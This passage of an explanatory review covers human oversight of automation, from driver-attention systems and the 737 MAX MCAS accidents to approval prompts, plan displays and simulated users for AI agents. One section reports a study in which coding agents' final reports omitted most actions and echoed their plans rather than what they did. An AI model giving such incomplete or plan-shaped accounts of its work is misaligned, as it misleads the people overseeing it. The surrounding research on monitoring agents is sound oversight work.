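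Goodrich and Boer (2003) argue in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* that designers can leave it to drivers to switch a system off if drivers can easily recognise when it has reached its limits. Otherwise the system has to make its limits clear and show when it is stopping. This principle would rule out relying on BlueCruise drivers to recognise the system's limits unaided, because they had no way to see from the road that the car would slow for a stopped vehicle at 60 mph but perhaps not at 70.

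The European safety-rating programme Euro NCAP has stricter rules for cameras. To get a top rating, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds, or for a total of ten seconds out of 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that followed these rules should have detected his distraction. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement, and NTSB has asked NHTSA to introduce one.

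Better detection might not have prevented the crash. The San Antonio driver had already received two warnings to watch the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and he went back to looking at the screen after the second. Relying on warnings also means assuming that a driver who looks up will keep watching the road. When a driver repeatedly needs warnings, that assumption is wrong, and the car could respond by slowing down or ending hands-free driving. BlueCruise would brake only if the driver never looked up during a series of alerts.

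According to Newsday, Ford responded that BlueCruise isn't fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention. Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* reports that drivers have now covered a billion miles with it hands-free. That mileage can't be turned into a crash rate without a reliable count of crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post the driver had written on an online forum.

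Fewer crashes in the official data don't show that Ford's system is much safer than Tesla's, because Tesla receives more information about crashes from its cars. By the end of 2025, Tesla had submitted 2,439 reports to NHTSA's database of crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total, while most other carmakers had submitted fewer than 32 each. Tesla's cars automatically send the company data about many crashes, whereas Ford's data programmes didn't even transmit whether an airbag had gone off.

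### Sharing the steering or taking turns

Carmakers could give drivers something to do instead of checking whether they are paying attention. Autopilot and BlueCruise use *traded control*, in which the person and the machine do the same task at different times. In *shared control*, they do it together. For example, a motor can gently turn the steering wheel towards the centre of the lane while the driver holds it. The driver feels which way the system is steering and can follow or resist it without switching it off.

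De Winter and colleagues disagree about whether drivers should share the steering with the automation or hand it over, and wrote their paper as a debate. Abbink argues for sharing as long as the driver is responsible for dealing with failures. In one simulator experiment, the automation failed without warning just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed in their lane, while everyone who had handed it over left the road. Abbink also thinks that drivers learn what the system can and can't do by feeling its forces, the way a rider gets to know a horse.

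De Winter replies that riding horses is dangerous, and that a sensor failing right before a bend is about the worst luck a driver could have. Shared control gives only modest benefits in ordinary driving. In one study it reduced the average distance from the centre of a narrow lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, but people also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which may cancel out some of the gain in safety. The system will also sometimes misjudge what the driver intends. If it steers to stay in the lane while the driver wants to overtake, the two steer against each other, and an annoyed driver may switch it off.

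De Winter's best evidence comes from a simulator in which people were about to hit a pedestrian, and the car either steered around the pedestrian by itself or only guided the driver's hands. The results suggest that keeping the driver involved would cause far more crashes than it prevents if the automation makes the right move in 99% of emergencies and a disastrous one in the other 1%. De Winter calculates that 1,000 emergencies would then lead to 10 collisions if the car steers alone, 55 if it guides the driver strongly and 228 if it guides them weakly.

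This is a good argument for automatic emergency steering and braking, but a weaker one for partial automation. In the simulator, the car had detected the pedestrian and identified the right response. The drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia needed to act because their cars hadn't responded to the hazard. Abbink also notes that nobody presses the accelerator and trusts emergency braking to keep them safe, so the feature doesn't tempt people to stop watching the road.

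Petermeijer, the third author, suggests that the choice should depend on how much notice the system can give. Trading control is reasonable on simple roads where the car can warn the driver well in advance. One Mercedes-Benz system, for example, lets drivers read or work, but only on certain motorways at up to 60 km/h, and can give them ten seconds' notice to take over. Where nobody can predict when the system will fail, as in a city, the driver should keep steering. The suggestion is plausible, but de Winter and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis, and few experiments have directly compared the two kinds of control.

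By that standard, partial automation at motorway speed is hard to defend when the driver may get no notice at all. But shared control also assumes that drivers will keep paying attention, an assumption that has already failed once. Petermeijer points out that little evidence shows that keeping drivers' hands busy keeps their minds on the road. After long use, drivers might steer along with the system while thinking about something else.

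### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask their users to approve each important step, such as running a command or deleting a file. The designers assume that the user reads and understands the request, but a user can click "approve" without doing either, just as a driver can keep a hand on the steering wheel without watching the road. Bainbridge describes a similar, older practice in which managers made operators write down instrument readings to keep them attentive, but people could record the numbers without noticing what they were.

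As with doctors who override alerts, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are checking requests. Suppose an agent makes 500 requests and ten of them are harmful. A user who checks perfectly approves 98% of the requests, and one who approves everything without reading approves 100%. To tell them apart, a developer has to know how many of the ten harmful requests each refused. This is hard to measure in ordinary use, because the developer would first have to know which requests were harmful.

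Agents have a big advantage over cars because they can usually wait. A user who has lost track of what an agent is doing can take half an hour to catch up, like the operators who came in early for their shift, while a driver may have five seconds. But the user has to realise they have lost track, and they have little reason to suspect it when a request looks like the previous 50.

Even a careful user may be unable to judge the request. Bainbridge observed that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. If a computer takes more into account than a person can follow, the person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Someone who asks an agent to write software because they can't program is in this position from the start. Bainbridge proposed that a computer whose decisions need checking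 should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. A coding agent could make small changes and explain each one in plain language, but the user would then save less time than they had hoped.

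## Actions the user did not expect

A machine can surprise even people who are watching it closely. In Kambhampati's rescue example, the robot took a sensible route, but it was wrong about what the commander knew, so it didn't explain the change of plan. Designers make the same mistake when they misjudge what users will expect a machine to do or how users will interpret its actions. The best-studied cases come from airliners, whose pilots are trained professionals.

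### Modes and automation surprises

A *mode* is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. For example, the A key types a capital letter when Caps Lock is on. People make a *mode error* when they do something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Caps Lock stays on until somebody presses the key, but an autopilot can change modes by itself, such as when it reaches a target altitude or when a steep climb makes the aircraft too slow.

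The 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 short of the runway at Bangalore shows how dangerous unexpected actions can be. When the aircraft came within 200 feet of the altitude the crew had selected, the autopilot entered a mode for levelling off. A pilot then selected a lower altitude, which in that mode also switched the autopilot to "open descent". In open descent, the engines idle, and the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose and ignores any altitude limits programmed earlier. To hold its speed without engine power, the aircraft had to descend very quickly. The pilot probably didn't know that selecting an altitude at that moment would change the mode, so they had no reason to check. The crew realised what had happened about ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines idling.

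*Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses the term "automation surprise" for something the automation does, or fails to do, that the crew didn't expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing and will do next. All three conditions seem to have been present at Bangalore.

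Woods and Sarter based this on a series of studies with airline pilots. In one, 20 pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the experimenters asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the power back up after a pilot reduces it, so the pilot has to switch the automatic throttle off. Sixteen of the 20 left out this step, though three of them remembered it when asked directly. During the approach, the experimenters cut off the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots were looking at the right display but took several minutes to notice, because the only sign was that some markings had disappeared.

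Most of these pilots handled routine tasks well. They had little chance on ordinary flights to discover what they didn't know, and some said afterwards that they had never realised there was a gap in their knowledge. Designers therefore can't find out whether users understand a system just by asking them.

Woods and Sarter also found that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from the aircraft's movement, not its displays, which can leave them little time to respond. The active modes appear as short labels on the main flight display, and one pilot complained that changes can "sneak in unless you stare at it". Woods and Sarter want displays that draw attention to changes, show what will happen next and let pilots spot an abnormal pattern at a glance. The moving map already does this for the aircraft's route, but an equivalent for climbs and descents is harder to design.

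An autopilot can also hide a growing problem by compensating for it. If ice builds up more on one wing than the other, the autopilot may silently correct for the difference until it reaches its limit, and the pilot then has to take over an aircraft that is already hard to control. A human copilot would have mentioned that the aircraft was getting harder to fly. A good display would show this too, but pilots would soon ignore alerts for every small correction.

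### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. Its tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An aircraft stalls if this angle becomes too large. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counteract the engines' effect. MCAS automatically moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

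According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the two fatal 737 MAX accidents, the flight-control software MCAS moved the stabiliser when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a certain threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later.

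Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it shouldn't. It assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counteract it with the normal flight controls, without a special procedure
- doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength
- pilots would act immediately to reduce the force they needed to hold the controls, for example by readjusting the stabiliser
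- they would follow the procedures they had memorised for the fault.

Boeing expected that if the stabiliser kept moving, pilots would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes disconnecting the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

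Boeing also had pilots try out the fault in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots saw a wheel beside them turn, felt the controls get heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faults that could cause this, such as a false angle-of-attack reading. A false reading also sets off the *stick shaker*, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and makes the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, which triggers an alert for each. At best, the tests showed that pilots could cope with a moving stabiliser when nothing else seemed to be wrong.

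### Three flights with a false reading

The Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed in October 2018 also had a false sensor reading on its previous flight, with a different crew. The left sensor showed an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one, and the captain's stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was making them by itself. The captain then turned off the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

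The next crew had the same 20-degree difference and the same warnings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots kept correcting it with the switches on the control wheel. They didn't fully counter the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

After that accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots with these symptoms to set the switches to cutout and leave them there. Four months later, an Ethiopian Airlines crew had the same problem when one sensor read 59 degrees higher than the other. They discussed the switches and apparently used them soon after the second nose-down movement. But the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, they seem to have turned the motor back on and briefly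 moved the stabiliser the right way. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the one that landed safely. Knowing the right procedure wasn't enough for the Ethiopian crew. The timing of MCAS may also have misled pilots. Boeing expected them to recognise continuous movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for only up to about ten seconds at a time. It also stopped whenever the pilots corrected it, so each correction would have seemed to work.

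### The other causes

Boeing's model of pilots was one of several causes of the accidents. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and a system that compared both sensors could have detected the fault and stayed off, even if Boeing had been just as wrong about pilots. The NTSB also notes that training, operation and previous experience can affect how pilots respond.

But the assumption about pilots may have allowed other weaknesses to remain in the design. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, it classified a false activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The category determines how strict the safety requirements are. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would respond slowly or wrongly, it might have chosen a more serious category, and the stricter requirements might have ruled out relying on one sensor.

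The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing, and then all other manufacturers of large airliners certified in the United States, to redo any assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, taking account of every alert the fault could trigger. It also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem, develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. Finally, it asked the FAA to set standards for cockpit systems that show a crew which problem to deal with first, and to make such systems compulsory. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had already found that nobody could estimate how likely people were to make mistakes with a particular design.

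The FAA grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and allowed it to fly again in November 2020 with new software and extra pilot training. MCAS now compares the two sensors, activates only once each time they detect a high angle, and can't push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the control column. The aircraft now depends less on how quickly pilots recognise a fault, which is safer than relying on a better estimate of their reaction time. But these changes apply to one system on one aircraft, and the NTSB was concerned that other systems might have been designed with the same assumptions.

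### Measuring the gap between plan and expectation

Researchers who study automated planning have a way of calculating how strange a machine's behaviour will seem. In Kambhampati's notation, $M^R$ is the model the system actually plans with and $M^R_h$ is the user's idea of that model. Each includes a goal, a starting situation, and what every action requires, costs and achieves. Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of plan $\pi$ according to model $M$, and let $C^*_M$ be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The system chooses the plan that is cheapest in $M^R$. To the user, that plan seems wasteful by

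$$\text{gap}(\pi) = C(\pi, M^R_h) - C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

If the gap is zero, the user might have chosen the same plan, so it needs no explanation. The gap is infinite if the user thinks the plan can't work.

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a block across a room. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives across and puts the block down. A user who doesn't know that the robot can topple over with its arm out won't expect it to tuck the arm in. If each action counts as 1, the robot's plan totals 4 and the plan the user expects totals 3, so the gap is 1.

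The robot can correct the user's model by telling the user that it has to tuck in its arm before driving. Chakraborti and colleagues call this *model reconciliation*, because the explanation changes the user's model until the plan makes sense in it. The user doesn't need to know everything about the robot. For example, the robot also has to lower its torso before driving, which it does automatically when it tucks in its arm, but the user can understand the plan without knowing this.

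But the shortest explanation can stop working if the user learns more. Suppose she later hears that the robot has to lower its torso before driving, but not that tucking in the arm does this. She will then expect a separate lowering step, and the robot's plan will seem impossible. The robot can prevent this by telling her at the start that it has to tuck in its arm and that this lowers its torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if nothing else the user could learn about the robot's model would undermine it. A monotonic explanation may be longer, so the designer has to weigh the extra reading against the risk of confusion later.

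### The cost of behaving predictably

The system can also close the gap by doing what the user expects. This is called *explicable planning*, and it means giving up some efficiency to be easier to understand. It isn't always possible, as with the robot with the block, which can't skip the tucking because it would fall over.

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by lift in 6 minutes or through the main hall in 10. A nurse remembers the lift as slow and thinks that route takes 15 minutes, because she doesn't know that engineers have repaired it. To her, taking the lift seems to waste 5 minutes. The robot could choose the route with the lowest value of

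$$C(\pi, M^R) + \lambda \times \text{gap}(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ is how much it matters to avoid surprising her. The lift scores $6 + 5\lambda$ and the hall scores 10, so the robot should take the hall if $\lambda$ is above 0.8. That costs 4 minutes per delivery, or 80 minutes over 20 deliveries. Telling the nurse about the repair might take one minute, once. Predictable behaviour is therefore most useful when the user has no time for an explanation or will rarely need it again.

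Both methods depend on the system's estimate of what the user expects, $\widetilde{M}^R_h$. If the robot wrongly believes that the nurse has heard about the repair, it calculates a gap of zero and explains nothing, like the rescue robot. If it wrongly believes that she hasn't heard, it wastes 4 minutes on each delivery or tells her something she already knows.

Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the robot has the user's model. They also assume that the user can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. They tested how efficiently their method finds explanations, but not whether people find those explanations helpful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that a plan can have several shortest explanations, and that people value some more than others.

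A system can explain itself without words. Zahedi and colleagues describe robots that move in a way that makes their goal obvious, and others that show their limits by visibly attempting something they can't do. But users need any explanation in time. MCAS could act again within five seconds, while the crew were already dealing with several warnings, so pilots needed to understand it before takeoff.

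### Showing people what an agent plans and does

Many AI agents display a plan before they start, a running commentary while they work and a summary at the end. These displays should make an agent's actions less surprising, but they usually give everyone the same information, regardless of what each user doesn't know. Researchers have mostly measured users' awareness, trust and ability to find errors rather than their surprise.

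*Morae* (2025) reports encouraging results for an agent that gives blind and low-vision users audio feedback at each step and confirms when it has finished. Users rated their awareness of its actions at 6.20 on average, compared with 4.90 for OpenAI's Operator and 3.50 for another agent, TaxyAI. They felt better informed, but the ratings don't measure whether they would have caught a mistake.

Surprise can also help an attentive user notice that something may be wrong. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent, largely because they often stopped it when it did something unexpected. But the agent's written plan appeared beside its live actions, and eight participants described switching between the two and often missing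 actions that went by too quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

A plan can also reassure people when it shouldn't. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people worked with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much users took part in planning and execution. Taking part helped users repair poor plans and correct errors, but it didn't make them better at trusting the agent only when its result was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Taking part was also mentally demanding, and in some tasks users made the plan worse.

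Better displays may save time without preventing mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, first watched 12 employees of a large technology company use an agent that showed its plan, actions and screenshots. Ten of the 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping basket and believed this, although the basket contained only two.

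Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. In a test, another 12 people found errors faster with this display, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who missed one with the old display. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But a clearer account of the agent's process could plausibly increase people's confidence, because the researchers had already seen people defend wrong answers by saying that the process looked reasonable.

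Two displays from later in 2026 also had mixed results. *Task-State Governance* (2026) tested a display that shows the state of a task and points the user can return to. The 37 participants trusted the agent more with it and felt better able to recover from errors, but they didn't find the agent significantly more transparent, and extra trust is only useful if the agent deserves it. *ParallelPilot* (2026) helped programmers running several coding agents at once notice when they should step in, but it didn't significantly improve how well their interventions worked. Some participants said that tracking the agents on their own had helped them feel in control, and the display had taken over that work.

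People who understand a system better may supervise it less carefully. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical sentences. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had also learned how it worked. The second group understood it better and found it easier to use, but they accepted more of the flawed suggestions and left more errors in their letters. A pilot study with eight people had suggested the opposite, so the result needs repeating. It may also not apply to people who learn the specific situations in which a system fails, which is what pilots needed to know about MCAS.

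A display can mislead people just by leaving things out. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' plans and final reports with the software's log of what the agents did, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in 11. A good summary has to leave out most details, such as the name of every file the agent opened. But reports covered no more of the work in sessions that later needed human correction, so users couldn't rely on them for extra detail when something had gone wrong.

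The more an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. If the user has read the plan, the report may confirm their expectations when those expectations most need correcting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich couldn't reliably measure how often the reports made false claims, so the resemblance may come from what agents left out.

The log offers a way around this, because the agent doesn't write it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure the departure from a plan $P$ in a log $L$ as

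$$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \frac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of planned steps and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits, the divergence is one third. Software could calculate this during a task and alert the user to the missing test.

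The measure compares only types of action, though, so an agent that edited the wrong file would score zero. A useful alert system would also have to compare the files and pick out the departures that matter to the user. The programmers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) tended to become less involved as they grew more confident in an agent, and even those who looked at its displayed reasoning didn't always find it easy to use. They would probably soon stop paying attention to alerts about every extra file the agent opened.

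## Training and testing assistants on simulated users

An assistant that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people could give it, so developers often have it practise with a simulated user instead.

### Learning to cook with a partner

The simplest simulated user is a copy of the assistant itself. Training with such a copy, known as *self-play*, has produced programs that beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why self-play works less well when the other player is a partner. In one of their examples, a program that plans for a perfect opponent scores 7 points instead of 3 when the opponent makes a mistake. When a partner makes a mistake, both players suffer. A program that plans for a perfect partner picks the option worth 8 points, but gets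 only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and score points by delivering onion soup. Some agents practised with copies of themselves, some with a small group of other agents, and some with a program that imitated people. The researchers had recorded about 16 games by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used one part of the recordings to build this program and the rest to build a second imitation program for testing the agents.

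Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents trained with the imitation of human play scored significantly higher overall. They were ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best of the others in the other two. But Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games, including many in which people mostly obstructed the agent to see what it would do. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Real users also like to test the limits of a new product, so the weaker result may be more realistic.

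Self-play agents do badly with people because an agent and its copy settle on one way of doing things and never have to deal with another. In one kitchen, the self-play agents used only the top one of two pots. People used both, so the agent would wait for its partner to collect soup from the top pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agents trained on human play used both pots and sometimes gave way themselves.

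The difference was larger in simulation, where the second imitation program took the person's place. Carroll and colleagues suggest that real people learn to work around an agent's habits, which the imitation program couldn't do. Their adapting mostly helps self-play agents, because those agents have more habits to work around.

An agent can also rely too heavily on a model of human play. Carroll and colleagues tried a planning program that calculated the best response to whatever its model predicted the partner would do. It did well when the model was exactly right, but with a model built from different recordings of the same game, it often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

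### Varied partners

Practising with an imitation of people may help an agent only because the imitation is less predictable than a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues doubted this, but suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested a version of this suggestion. They trained a group of partners by self-play in randomly generated kitchens, and kept copies from early, middle and late in training so that the partners differed in skill. They then trained a new agent with all of these partners.

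This agent scored higher than five others in games with 73 real players, set in two kitchens it had never seen. The players also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. The study shows that practice partners can be useful without being realistic, but not that variety is better than human data, because none of the other five agents had practised with a model of human play.

Variety among training partners only helps if it covers the ways real users differ. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. Tomato soup takes more moves, so partners trained to get a high score all make onion soup, however much their methods vary. An agent trained with them will spoil the plan of a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes.

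Human data doesn't guarantee enough variety either. According to *OvercookedV2* (2025), even agents trained with a model of human play stop making progress if a person does something as harmless as leaving plates on several counters. Some stand in a corner, and others keep picking up and putting down the same onion.

### Choosing a model of the player

AssistanceZero, the Minecraft assistant, also practised with a model of a human player, but Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models before choosing one. The player is building a house from a plan the assistant can't see. A correct change to a block earns one point and a wrong change loses one. To collect examples of human play, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 sessions, and an experienced player helped in half of them.

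Two of the models learned only to finish the house as efficiently as possible, three imitated the recordings, and three combined imitation with planning. The table compares the best predictor of each type with real people.

| Model of the player | Error in predicting people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder | 6.85 | 100% |
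| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The efficient builder was much too fast and rarely did what a person would do next. Imitation predicted single actions best, but its small mistakes added up, so it fell far behind. Adding planning made the predictions slightly worse but the building speed much more realistic.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each model and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with efficient builders did worst, and those trained with imitation plus planning generally did best. A developer who looked only at prediction error would have chosen pure imitation instead.

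In the test with real users, 16 people built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player removed a block or two, it would remove the rest of the extra blocks.

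This is encouraging evidence that a model based on only five people can prepare an assistant for others. But the players could see a transparent blueprint of the finished house, so they all knew exactly what they wanted. The study couldn't test how the assistant would work with someone still deciding on the design.

### Language models that play customers

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that chatbots could learn in a similar way, with a language model prompted to act as the person. Developers already use simulated users to test agents. In τ-bench, a popular test of customer-service agents, a language model plays a customer. It is privately instructed to make a request, such as returning an air purifier, and discusses it with the agent. Software then checks whether the company's records have changed as they should.

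Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks, and compared them with 31 language models given the same tasks and the same agent. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it resembled people. The score averages six parts: style, sharing of information, requests for clarification, reactions to errors, how often the agent succeeded, and ratings of the agent. For each measured behaviour, such as the percentage of polite messages, the match between the simulator's rate $M$ and the human rate $H$ is

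$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}.$$

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15.3% of people's, a match score of about 48. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. These scores may overstate how closely the simulators match people, because most of the behavioural measures compare averages. A simulator that was always moderately polite could match a population in which half the customers were very polite and half were rude.

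The simulators were easier for the agent to deal with than people were. A person returning an air purifier typed only a name and postcode when the agent asked for them, and took eight turns to finish. In the same task, GPT-4o wrote full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number and finished in three turns. When the agent found the wrong booking in another task, the person only repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Simulators also tended to rate the agent higher than people did on seeming human and being worth using again.

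Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which an automated judge rated the person as having played the role well and filled in the survey responsibly. This was reasonable, because some paid participants don't try. But as with the discarded Overcooked games, this filter may have removed people who were behaving as difficult customers do, and made the human group look more like the simulators.

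Similar differences appear outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared how 146 people and a set of simulated users planned trips, meals, gifts or a course of study. People more often worked through the problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at the start, except when choosing gifts. An assistant tuned on the simulated conversations could easily give people a full itinerary when they had only asked which month to travel.

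### Whether simulation inflates success

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern. They used 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six difficulty levels, with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

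Testing with simulated users underestimated the agent's success with Americans on the hardest tasks, where it succeeded 0% of the time in simulation and 30.8% with Americans. Testing this way overestimated its success on moderately difficult tasks, where the rates were 60% in simulation and 39.0% with Americans.

The result for the hardest tasks is probably partly a statistical artefact. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five simulated runs, then used those same runs as the simulated success rate. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time will fail all five runs about 17% of the time, and the task will then be labelled 0%. The agent's true success rate with simulated users was probably higher than 0% on some of these tasks.

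Averaging over all six levels avoids this problem. The simulated average is 50% by design, and the agent's success rate with Americans was 45.2%, so Seshadri and colleagues also found some inflation overall, though much less than the worst cases in the other study. The studies used different agents and tasks, which may explain the rest of the difference. A developer can't assume that simulated results are too high by some fixed amount, and Bean and colleagues found the same with simulated patients.

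An agent's score also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A difference of nearly nine points is enough to make one agent appear clearly better than another if their developers tested them with different simulators.

### Who the simulated user resembles

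Seshadri and colleagues also measured the gap between simulated success rates and those of different groups of people, averaged over the six difficulty levels. Among Americans, the gap was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country, the gap was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English.

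The agent itself worked less well for some of these people. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American English. Among speakers aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. A simulated user gives a single success rate for everyone, so a developer who relied on it wouldn't discover that the agent failed about two-thirds of the time with older speakers of African American English.

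Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind. With simulated users, they blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures and the user alone for 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. The experiment may have caused some of these human errors. A participant who overlooks one line of a script fails the task, but a real customer has no script and is less likely to forget which item they want to return. Real customers may therefore succeed more often than the human participants in both τ-bench studies did.

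### Simulated users inside training

A simulated user that takes part in training can shape the agent's habits, whereas a misleading test can be corrected later. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) examined seven language models that might serve as the simulated user. They kept the agent the same, gave each simulator 375 tasks and checked whether it followed its own instructions, such as waiting to be asked before giving information. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator.

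The simulated users' most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated customer opened with a name and phone number that the agent was supposed to ask for. The fault had little effect on the agent's success rate, so a developer who checked only that rate would miss it. But in successful conversations with users who had this fault, the agent made about one fewer tool call on average and asked fewer questions.

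Training reinforces behaviour that scores well, so an agent that practises with simulated users who usually volunteer every detail may not learn to ask. Suppose one agent always asks for missing details and succeeds 80% of the time. Another never asks, and succeeds 90% of the time if the user volunteers everything and 40% if they don't. If simulated users volunteer everything in 90% of conversations, the agent that never asks succeeds 85% of the time, and training reinforces its behaviour. If real users do so only half the time, it succeeds with them 65% of the time, less often than the agent that asks.

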